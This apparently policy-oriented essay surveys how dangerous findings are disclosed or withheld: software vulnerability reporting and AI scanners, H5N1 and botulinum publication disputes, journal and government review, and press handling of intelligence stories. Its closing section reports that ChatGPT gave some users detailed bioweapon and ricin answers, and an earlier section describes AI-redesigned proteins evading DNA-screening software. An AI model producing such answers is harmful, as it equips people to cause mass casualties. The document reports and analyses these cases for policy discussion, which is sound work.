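Much of the affected software is free, and volunteers often maintain it. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing. By early November he had analysed 34, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

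Other maintainers have been happier. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called early AI reports "appalling" but said that Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reported that, in a test of 97 of the scanner's serious findings across 48 projects, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. Neither this test nor Stenberg's experience gives a reliable error rate, because Anthropic published the test of its own product and Stenberg's experience covers only one project. Even when a report is accurate, maintainers need time to check it and fix the flaw.

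The scanner gets findings that no human has reviewed to maintainers faster, but Anthropic sets no 90-day deadline for them, which removes the pressure to fix the flaws. The pressure is increasing for reviewed findings, and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "just burn out and give up."

Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening their deadlines because other people with AI models may find the same flaws. In the spring of 2026, Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the makers of Linux distributions to keep a flaw secret for five days. A longer period would not have helped them, because others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, when no distribution had a patch ready (The Decoder, *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*).

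### What governments require

China's rules on product vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, let the state learn of flaws early and give it some control over their publication. A company must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. To publish before the vendor has a fix, researchers must first consult the vendor and have two ministries assess the case. They may not share unpublished details with anyone abroad except the vendor.

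The rules let officials warn affected organisations early, but they also give the state knowledge of unpatched flaws. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how the flaw reports reach bodies that work with China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to give notice only when attackers are already using a flaw or a severe incident has affected a product's security. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act does not make researchers wait for permission to publish. While lawmakers were negotiating the Act in 2023, more than fifty security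 experts warned in an open letter that agencies would hold details of unpatched flaws, which spies could use or thieves could steal.

The United States does not generally require private finders to report flaws to the government. Its Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws known to federal agencies but not to the public. Under a charter published in 2017, a board of officials from intelligence, defence and civilian departments weighs a flaw's value for spying or police work against the risk to the software's users. The board then decides whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret, and each year it reviews the flaws it has kept secret. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, but did not say how many it had kept secret. The charter also allows exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with outside partners.

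### When the agency asking for delay uses flaws itself

The NSA runs the board's secretariat. It protects government systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want American companies to fix a flaw that it also wants to keep using abroad. It reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for years and exploited it with a tool called EternalBlue. After somebody stole the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April, which let criminals and hostile states use it against unpatched computers. In May, the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted British hospitals.

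The US National Security Agency does sometimes disclose flaws. In January 2020 it publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, which could have let an attacker pass off malicious software as genuine.

If the NSA asks a developer to keep a flaw secret for another three months, the developer can't easily tell whether the agency is protecting users or its own spying. The developer can ask whether it may tell the vendor, since a request to keep the flaw from the vendor is a request to leave it unfixed. An agency that wants the flaw fixed has good reason to let the vendor start immediately, even if it wants the public to wait. The developer could also report the flaw to CERT/CC, which doesn't spy on foreign networks, before any intelligence agency learns of it.

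### A cipher that takes years to replace

The usual disclosure periods are designed for flaws that a vendor can patch in weeks, with users installing the patch soon afterwards. A weakness in a cipher often can't be fixed this way. Standards bodies have to choose a replacement, and every browser, bank card and industrial controller that uses the old cipher has to change. In March 2013 researchers published an attack on RC4, a cipher that then protected much web traffic. The internet's standards body banned RC4 from secure web connections in February 2015. The main browsers dropped it in early 2016, nearly three years after the attack was published, even though better ciphers had been available all along.

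CERT/CC's exception for changes to an established standard could cover a weakness in a widely used cipher. Anthropic says it will work out a timetable with vendors when a flaw requires a new specification. But thousands of vendors use such a cipher, too many to keep a secret, and the finder can't wait for all of them to fix their products. Most systems will still be exposed if the finder publishes a practical attack after 90 days, but most organisations will have no reason to start replacing the cipher if the finder says nothing for five years.

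A finder could instead publish in stages, naming the cipher and the severity immediately, posting a hash of the full paper, and holding back the method until a fixed date. The early warning would let users start replacing the cipher, but it would also help other researchers, and other people's models, find the flaw. Google withheld its quantum circuits in much the same way, and they did not stay secret for long.

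## Review by journals and funders in biology

Biologists with a dangerous finding can't expect a fix within 90 days, because no vendor can patch a pathogen and a vaccine or treatment may take years. Their field relies more on funders, universities and journals to hold back papers. These institutions can do so without going to court because researchers need grants, laboratories and somewhere to publish.

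### Who can stop a paper

Some legitimate biology research is dual-use, meaning someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. A funder can refuse to pay for such an experiment, or pay only if the researchers follow a plan for communicating their results. A university committee can check the work as it proceeds. When researchers submit a paper, the journal's editors can ask security experts to read it alongside the usual scientific referees. In 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, agreed that they might ask for changes to a paper, or reject it, if the potential harm outweighed the benefits.

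Editors and officials can also consult the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government. Its advice is not binding. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board "had no legal authority" over publication in its best-known case.

NSDD-189, the Reagan directive on federally funded research, also left the board few options to recommend between openness and classification, and officials could hardly classify a paper after an ordinary laboratory had done the work openly. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors have therefore nearly always published such papers in full, often with an editorial on their scientific value.

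Researchers themselves made most of the decisions to withhold something in the six cases below.

| Case | Who decided | Withheld material | Withheld from | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin in milk, 2005 | *PNAS*, at the health department's request | The whole paper | The public | Four weeks |
| H5N1 influenza, 2011–12 | The journals, on NSABB's advice, and the Dutch government for one paper | Both papers | Nearly everyone outside the reviews | About five and seven months |
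| New botulinum toxin, 2013 | The authors, with the editors' consent | The genetic sequence | Other researchers and the public | 14 months |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | The authors | The new molecules | Everyone else | No end date |
| AI-redesigned proteins, 2025 | The authors, with the consent of *Science* | At first everything, then sensitive data and code | The public, then anyone without approval | About two years, then no fixed date |
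| Evo 2 genome model, 2025 | The developers | Some viral genomes | The model | No end date |

### The two influenza papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for Congress, lists 604 confirmed human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. Almost all had caught the virus from poultry, and nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

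Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) identified genetic changes that let the H5N1 bird flu virus pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*. Fouchier had already described his result in general terms at a conference in September 2011 and then to journalists, so the public could know of the finding before anyone asked him to withhold part of it.

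NSABB reviewed both papers that autumn. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board voted unanimously against publishing either in full. The board asked *Science* orally on 30 November, and in writing the next day, to delete details of the method and the specific mutations, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The government announced the advice on 20 December.

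The board wanted the journals to report that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but to leave out details that it feared would let someone else make such a virus. It thought the world should know about the finding because governments would then take the risk of a pandemic more seriously. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* quotes the board's chairman, Paul Keim, as saying that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous."

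Supporters of full publication argued that health officials could get an early warning by looking for the same mutations in wild viruses. Others replied that surveillance was too patchy for this, and that a fixed list might distract people from other dangerous mutations. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to watch for what a virus could do than for particular mutations. That weakened the case for giving everyone the list, though scientists would still have needed the details to check the work. Gottron and Shea point out that there was no accepted way to calculate the probabilities on either side.

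Fouchier's group disagreed with the board but sent *Science* a shortened version, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a report by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. The editors of both journals waited until the government explained how legitimate researchers would get the missing details.

The flu researchers also agreed to stop some experiments, a separate decision from withholding the papers. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended it, and it lasted about a year.

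### The search for a way to share the details

In December, American officials promised to try to build a secure system that would let scientists and health officials around the world read the full papers. By March they had given up on having one ready for these two papers. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had cited "various legal and security impediments," according to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012).

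Export law was one of the obstacles. Both groups lost the exemption for openly shared research when they reluctantly agreed to limit who could read their papers, so American and Dutch export controls applied. When NSABB met again, officials needed special licences to let the foreign experts at the meeting read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their printed copies afterwards.

The other obstacle was finding someone to run the system. Ken Berns, another board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to pass on the details, and that "no agency was willing to take it on." Any agency that did would have had to decide which of the world's virologists to trust, explain each refusal, and answer for any leak.

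### The second vote

In February the World Health Organization gathered flu experts in Geneva, and 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The authors presented new data there and revised their papers. The US health department then asked NSABB to consider the new versions. The board met in private on 29 and 30 March and received a classified briefing.

This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not seem to enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. New evidence from the field had made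 the mutations look more useful for surveillance. The majority also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding health information and would share less of their own.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone who wanted to misuse it. They understood it to show that his modified viruses spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the natural strain. They also doubted that health officials could use the mutations to spot an outbreak in time. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, supported publishing Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's, according to NHPR (2012).

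The board was judging revised papers with new data, and its options had also changed. In December it had expected selected readers to get the full details, but by March it could only recommend publishing them or keeping them from everyone. Imperiale and Berns both said this narrower choice influenced the outcome, and even the dissenters agreed on the "critical need" for a way to share sensitive results.

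One of the members, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had stacked the meeting in favour of publication (Maher, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). NIH rejected this, partly by saying that its staff had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comment from him (CIDRAP, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*). Osterholm directs the Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP's news.

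Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* that NIH's director and the health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, but *Science* had to wait for the Dutch government.

### The Dutch export licence

The American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which saw an export licence as its only instrument, according to slides on the website of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). In March 2012 the Dutch health minister said that Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union. The trade minister thought the government could block the paper by refusing the permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*.

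Fouchier argued that his work was basic science and therefore exempt. He at first planned to publish without a permit, although a ministry spokeswoman quoted in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* said he could face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine. The Dutch government wanted to act before he submitted the revised paper because, Fouchier told NPR, *Science* would have a First Amendment right to publish it once he did.

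Fouchier eventually applied for the export licence under protest. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that the government had granted it, and *Science* published the paper on 22 June. American officials had asked for cuts and then dropped the request. The Dutch government could threaten Fouchier with prison, even though it had not funded the advisory board or run either journal.

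Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, which meant similar Dutch studies would also need permits, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the appeals court thought the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for the licence and received it. The annulment left Dutch scientists without a final answer on whether they need permission to publish such work.

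### Two papers on botulinum toxin

In the spring of 2005, *PNAS* was about to publish a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford that modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin and ways to prevent it. Stewart Simonson, a senior official at the US health department, asked the journal not to publish it. He wrote that publication could have "very serious public health and national security consequences," according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*.

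The journal postponed publication, which had been planned for 25 May, and met with officials. Wein thought the delay was reasonable, but he told Fox News that he had discussed the work with the department, the White House and the dairy industry the previous autumn. He had then sent the paper to a health official who asked for it, and when he got no reply, he assumed there was no problem.

*PNAS* published the paper in late June "as originally accepted," according to The Scientist. Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, explained the decision in an editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005). The department still disagreed, and its spokesman said that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any disaster. Alberts was the editor of *Science* six years later when Fouchier's paper arrived.

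The four weeks were useful in one respect. Alberts said the Academy had learned from officials that the dairy industry had improved its processing since the 2001 attacks, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Officials could have told Wein about these improvements months earlier.

Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick baby, and the available antitoxins did not seem to work against it. In October 2013, after consulting several federal agencies, the researchers themselves asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish their papers without the toxin's genetic sequence. The editors agreed and waived their rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication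 of dual use* that they knew of no earlier life-science paper published with information removed for security reasons.

A deputy editor said in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* that the journal planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, after hearing of early results from a study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The full study, published in June 2015, found that the existing licensed antitoxin blocked the toxin completely. Its lead author guessed that the California team had used an older, weaker product.

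The authors had warned of the danger and said what would end the secrecy. But Keim, by then the former chairman of NSABB, argued that withholding the sequence from everybody had delayed scientists trying to understand the toxin. Vetted laboratories could get the bacterium but had to work out the sequence again. Keim proposed sharing such data confidentially, through a neutral third party or with a mandatory release date, as CIDRAP reported. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues that withholding the sequence may have increased the risk.

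### AI and molecular design

The best-known early case with AI dates from 2022, when Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a short commentary, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Urbina and Ekins worked for a small American drug company that used AI to suggest new medicines. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, they tested whether the same software could suggest poisons. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The scores were only predictions, and the researchers made none of the molecules.

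"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", published in 2022, disclosed that AI could design toxic molecules and roughly how little effort the test had taken, but withheld the new molecules. The researchers acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. No official seems to have asked them to withhold anything, and other toxicologists had no way to get the full results and check how serious the danger was.

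In late 2023, Microsoft researchers preparing for a workshop found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to catch customers trying to buy something harmful. The researchers first told the industry's consortium and federal biosecurity experts, according to ChEnected's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). They then worked confidentially for ten months with partners, including four DNA companies, on tests and patches.

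*Science* published the paper in October 2025, about two years after the discovery. The team had generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. These redesigned proteins might not work as toxins, so the number measures the weakness in the screening, not the number of usable weapons. During the delay, the public and most legislators had no way to know about the weakness. The delay had a clearer purpose than the one in the H5N1 case, because the DNA companies could repair their software before outsiders learned how it failed.

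Even after the patches, the team did not want to publish everything. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom wanted full openness and others more restraint. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, in which the team sorted its data and code into tiers by hazard and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants for access must give their name, employer and purpose. An expert committee decides who gets access, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

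This is close to what Keim had proposed in 2015, and to what American officials had failed to build in 2012. IBBIS was willing to run the system, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to fund the work permanently. The terms allow IBBIS to release material when the risk has fallen, but Microsoft's account includes no deadline for doing so. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access. However, the restricted data could lose its export exemption because of the promise of secrecy, as the flu papers did.

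Developers can also withhold information from a model. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, was trained on the genomes of a huge range of organisms and can write new DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and reported that this made the model perform poorly on such viruses. The omission is easier to undo than IBBIS's restrictions on a file, because the genomes are still in public databases and anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. Other researchers reported later in 2025 that they had restored some of the missing ability. The developers limited what the model could do, but they openly described what they had left out and did not withhold any findings.

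### US policy after the May 2025 order

NSABB saw the H5N1 papers only after the experiments were over. The US government has since tried to identify such work when researchers first apply for funding. A March 2012 policy required extra scrutiny of federally funded work that involved any of 15 pathogens and toxins and was likely to have one of seven dangerous effects. In 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments. New review rules followed in 2017, and a 2024 policy combined them with the 2012 rules.

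The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The deadline passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) noted that September. The administration released a new policy on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

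The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. The definition no longer depends on whether the agent is on a fixed list. If it is uncertain whether a project would produce such a result, a university committee of at least five experts first weighs its risks and benefits. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Researchers who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

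The policy treats an information hazard as one of the possible serious consequences, so officials can refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what people would learn from it. A project's safety plan can also require the researchers to warn a journal before they submit a paper.

The policy places much weaker demands on the journals themselves. It says they "should consider" special review procedures and could examine risky papers more strictly than usual, but it gives no official the power to block one. It instructs universities more firmly to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. It doesn't explain how to recognise such information, so a cautious university might withhold a paper that no official has objected to.

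Much of the system was unfinished when the policy came out. Agencies had until 18 October to create the national review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The funding suspension from May 2025 continues until the agencies' guidance and the new reviews are in place.

Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A laboratory with a federal grant can therefore use AI to design a new form of a biological agent, but it needs review before it proposes to make a risky one. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

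The policy can't stop privately funded work either, which it says would take a new law. Universities with federal life-science money must report risky private projects to their main funding agency once a year. The policy only encourages institutions without such money to set up similar reviews, although refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal funds. If an AI developer with no federal life-science funding finds that its model can design something dangerous, the policy does not require the developer to tell a funder, consult a committee or warn a journal.

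## Requests to newspapers and broadcasters

A reporter who learns of a dangerous finding from a leaker doesn't need a grant or a journal's approval to publish it, and usually hasn't signed a secrecy agreement, so American officials who want the story held can rarely do more than ask the editor.

### How officials learn of a story

Officials often learn from reporters what a newspaper knows. Before publishing, a reporter normally describes the story's main claims to the people it concerns and asks for comment, partly out of fairness and partly because those people may spot an error. This also gives officials time to ask the editor to drop the story, delay it or remove details.

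The NSA once posted a classified article on its website with the secret passages highlighted instead of blacked out, according to Secrecy News' *NSA Declassifies Secret Document After Publishing It*. When the newsletter asked about the article and said it intended to publish a copy, the agency took the article down and asked for four more days to answer questions. The newsletter agreed, but later called this a "futile gesture."

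For a more serious story, senior officials talk to senior editors. An editor will want to know what harm the officials expect, who would suffer it, and whether cutting a particular detail would prevent it. If officials say an intelligence agent will be out of danger by Monday, the editor can ask again then. A warning that the story would help terrorists is much harder to check, especially if the evidence is classified. The editor also has to consider what readers could do with the information, such as vote differently or stop using an insecure product.

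### The wiretapping story

On 16 December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA had been monitoring the international calls and emails of people inside the United States without the usual warrants. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau wrote the article, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *James Risen and Eric Lichtblau* reproduces. Nearly a dozen current and former officials had spoken to the reporters anonymously because they were worried about the program's legality and oversight.

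The White House asked the *Times* not to publish the story, arguing that it could jeopardise investigations and alert would-be terrorists that they might be under scrutiny. After meeting senior officials, the *Times* delayed the story for a year to do more reporting and left out some information that officials said could help terrorists.

According to a forum copy of *The Silence at the New York Times*, a column by the newspaper's public editor, executive editor Bill Keller said the *Times* originally delayed the story on national security grounds and because officials had assured it that everyone in government believed the eavesdropping was legal. Keller said the newspaper decided to publish once it found that the legal doubts were more serious than it had thought and that it could tell the story without the most sensitive technical details.

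The newspaper had relied on the government's unreliable assurance that the program was legal. Risen and Lichtblau reported in the published article that objections from officials, government lawyers and a judge had led the administration to suspend parts of the program in mid-2004.

The delay also kept the program secret through the presidential election of November 2004. Salon (2006) had asked the *Times* whether it knew about the wiretapping before the vote, but got no answer. Byron Calame, the public editor, kept asking and established that it had known. emptywheel's *The Gray Lady's Gray Area* quotes his finding that the newspaper had a fresh draft days before the election. Keller told Calame that the paper held the article partly out of fairness, since a candidate needs time to respond to a damaging article.

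The *New York Times* may also have published in 2005 because one of its own reporters, Risen, had written a book that was about to reveal the program. Journalists familiar with the internal discussions told the *Los Angeles Times* that the book prompted publication. *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story* doesn't name them. Their explanation is compatible with Keller's, but it suggests that the delay might have lasted longer if the *New York Times* had been the only possible publisher.

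### The Yemen plot

In May 2012 the Associated Press (AP) agreed to a much shorter delay. Its reporters had learned that the CIA had stopped al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen from blowing up an airliner bound for the United States. The White House and the CIA asked the AP to wait because an intelligence operation was still under way, and the AP held the story for several days.

The AP had already accepted a delay to protect an operation. On Monday 7 May, officials told the AP that their security concerns had eased, but asked it to wait until the administration could announce the news on Tuesday. The AP refused this second delay, which would mainly have let the government make the announcement, and published on Monday.

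Officials nevertheless condemned the leak. Other news organisations soon reported that the supposed bomber was an informant, and Attorney General Eric Holder later said that the leak had put Americans at risk. The AP's president, Gary Pruitt, replied that the AP had waited until officials said the danger had passed. He also thought the public should know about the plot because the White House had been saying it had no credible information about one. The conversations between officials and the AP are not public, so outsiders can't check what the officials said was safe to publish.

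### The encryption story of 2013

The *Times* refused to hold its next big story about the NSA but agreed to cuts. On 5 September 2013 it reported jointly with the *Guardian* and ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, that the agency had cracked or circumvented much of the encryption used online. The evidence came from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* said the agency had used supercomputers, court orders and "behind-the-scenes persuasion."

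Intelligence officials asked the *Times* and ProPublica not to publish because foreign targets might switch to encryption that was harder to read. Techdirt's *Feds Beg NY Times, Pro Publica Not To Reveal That They've Inserted* (2013) quotes the newspaper's explanation that both organisations removed some specific facts but published the story because the public needed to debate the program. Jill Abramson, then executive editor, called the decision "not a particularly anguished one."

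In *Why We Published the Decryption Story*, ProPublica's editors accepted that some criminals and terrorists would change how they communicated, and that the *Chicago Tribune* had been wrong in 1942 to suggest that the United States had broken Japan's naval code. But that code carried only military messages, they argued, while the NSA's methods also affected millions of ordinary people who thought their messages were private. The editors compared the program to a secret mind-reading machine. Such a machine would help catch terrorists, but the public could not demand safeguards without knowing it existed.

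The office of the Director of National Intelligence replied the next day that the NSA's codebreaking was no secret. It objected that the articles revealed classified details and gave adversaries a "road map." Before publication, however, the agency had argued that any reporting on the program would do harm, according to The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016). Officials would have had a stronger case if they had asked only for particular cuts from the start.

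The most disputed cut was in a budget document that the *Times* published. Security experts believed the missing words identified which encryption the NSA had compromised, which was what users most needed to know. Some editors worried that naming a system would lead terrorists to avoid it. Naming only some systems could also mislead other readers, because the documents did not identify most of the NSA's targets and readers might assume that any system the newspaper didn't mention was safe.

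In January 2016, after the discovery of a backdoor in equipment made by Juniper, *The Intercept* restored the passage. Readers had waited more than two years for it, and it referred only to "the two leading encryption chips" without naming them, so they still could not tell which products to avoid. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said he had heard that many foreign buyers had become suspicious of all American encryption products, although he suspected the NSA had compromised only a minority. Companies with sound products may have suffered because nobody had named the companies whose products were compromised.

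When newspapers publish a story jointly, a cut by one achieves little if another prints the missing words. Poynter's *NYT/Guardian/ProPublica collaboration* asked at the time whether all three organisations had removed the same facts.

### British DSMA notices

Officials and editors in Britain have a permanent channel for these conversations. The Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee, which brings together officials and representatives of the media, runs a system that dates from 1912. It publishes five standing notices describing the kinds of information that editors should seek advice about before publishing:

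- military operations, plans and capabilities
- weapons systems and equipment
- counter-terrorist forces, special forces and intelligence agencies, including their methods and communications
- sensitive property and other physical assets
- people in sensitive jobs, and their families

A journalist who is unsure about a story can call the committee's secretary or a deputy at any hour. The secretary asks the relevant department what would cause damage, then advises the journalist, often to leave out a name, a place or a technical detail. The secretary treats the conversation as confidential. If a sensitive story is already spreading, the secretary can also write to editors generally to remind them of the notices.

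The notices have no legal force, but following them doesn't protect an editor from prosecution under the Official Secrets Act, and the government can still ask a court for an injunction. In 2013 the *Guardian* published its first stories from the Snowden documents without consulting the secretary, who then circulated a reminder to British editors. That July, after officials had threatened legal action, the newspaper destroyed its London copies of the files while technicians from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ watched. It kept working from copies abroad and shared documents with the *New York Times*, partly because American law gave better protection against an injunction.

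An AI company's finding would not always fit these notices. If a model found a weakness in a cipher that British forces use, an editor would have a clear reason to call the secretary. The system less clearly covers a commercial chatbot that helps someone make poison, since that might not involve any military or intelligence secret. The committee's advice is also of little use with foreign online publishers who don't know about it.

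### Punishment after publication

The US government would find it hard to stop a newspaper from publishing, but could in theory prosecute it afterwards. Section 798 prohibits publishing classified information about codes and ciphers, codebreaking equipment, and the government's interception of communications. Prosecutors would have to show that a newspaper acted knowingly and wilfully, but probably not that it meant to harm the country.

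Congress passed section 798 in 1950, eight years after a grand jury declined to charge anyone over the *Chicago Tribune* article. In the Pentagon Papers case, one of the justices who voted to allow publication pointed to section 798 as a law that might be used later. After the wiretapping story, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that some statutes seemed to allow the government to prosecute journalists. The government did not charge the *Times*, and it has never convicted a newspaper under section 798.

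Section 798 would apply unevenly to AI findings about encryption. A reporter could publish a company's own unclassified attack on a cipher without violating the law, but the results of the NSA's AI-driven tests are probably classified. A newspaper that printed those results could be at risk even if a company had independently found the same weakness, because the law protects the government's classified version of the information.

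Sources face more legal risk than publishers. While investigating the Yemen leak, the Justice Department secretly obtained two months of records for more than 20 telephone lines used by the AP and its journalists. It did not tell the AP until May 2013, a year after the story ran. Donald Sachtleben, a former FBI agent, pleaded guilty to the leak and was sentenced to 43 months in prison for it. Risen spent years resisting a subpoena to identify a source for his book. The courts ruled against him, but prosecutors decided not to make him testify.

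The Justice Department largely stopped seizing reporters' records in leak investigations in 2021, then reversed that policy in April 2025. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, as part of a case against a government contractor. They took her phone, two laptops and a smartwatch, although the newspaper said investigators had told her she was not a target. In February a magistrate judge ruled that the court, rather than a government team, would examine the devices.

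A federal law from 1980 generally forbids searches for journalists' working materials. One exception applies when investigators suspect the journalist of an offence involving classified or national defence information, including an offence under section 798. Section 798 can therefore help justify a search even if prosecutors never charge a reporter under it. Seeing agents take a reporter's laptop may deter sources inside the government from contacting journalists.

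The secrecy statutes don't apply to a developer's employee who leaks an unclassified test result, though the employee may lose their job or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A newspaper that publishes the result faces less legal risk than the employee. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call about a matter of public concern, because he had taken no part in recording it.

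### The chatbot bioweapons investigation

On Saturday 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that it had given some of them detailed answers. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Outside experts reviewed the exchanges, and people familiar with the review said the experts had judged some of the answers "deadly accurate."

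Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that someone with only high-school biology could have followed some of the answers. The questions were about spreading pathogens through the air, making measles resistant to its vaccine, and producing the poison ricin. A Romanian account, *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, reports that the person who asked about ricin then said they wanted to kill their parents. It also says the *Journal* could not tell whether users were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbot's limits.

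The accounts disagree on when the queries were made. Pearl dates them to the summer of 2025, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes them as continuing since then, and the Romanian account dates the conversations to early 2026. The date matters because OpenAI changed its models and safeguards several times during that period.

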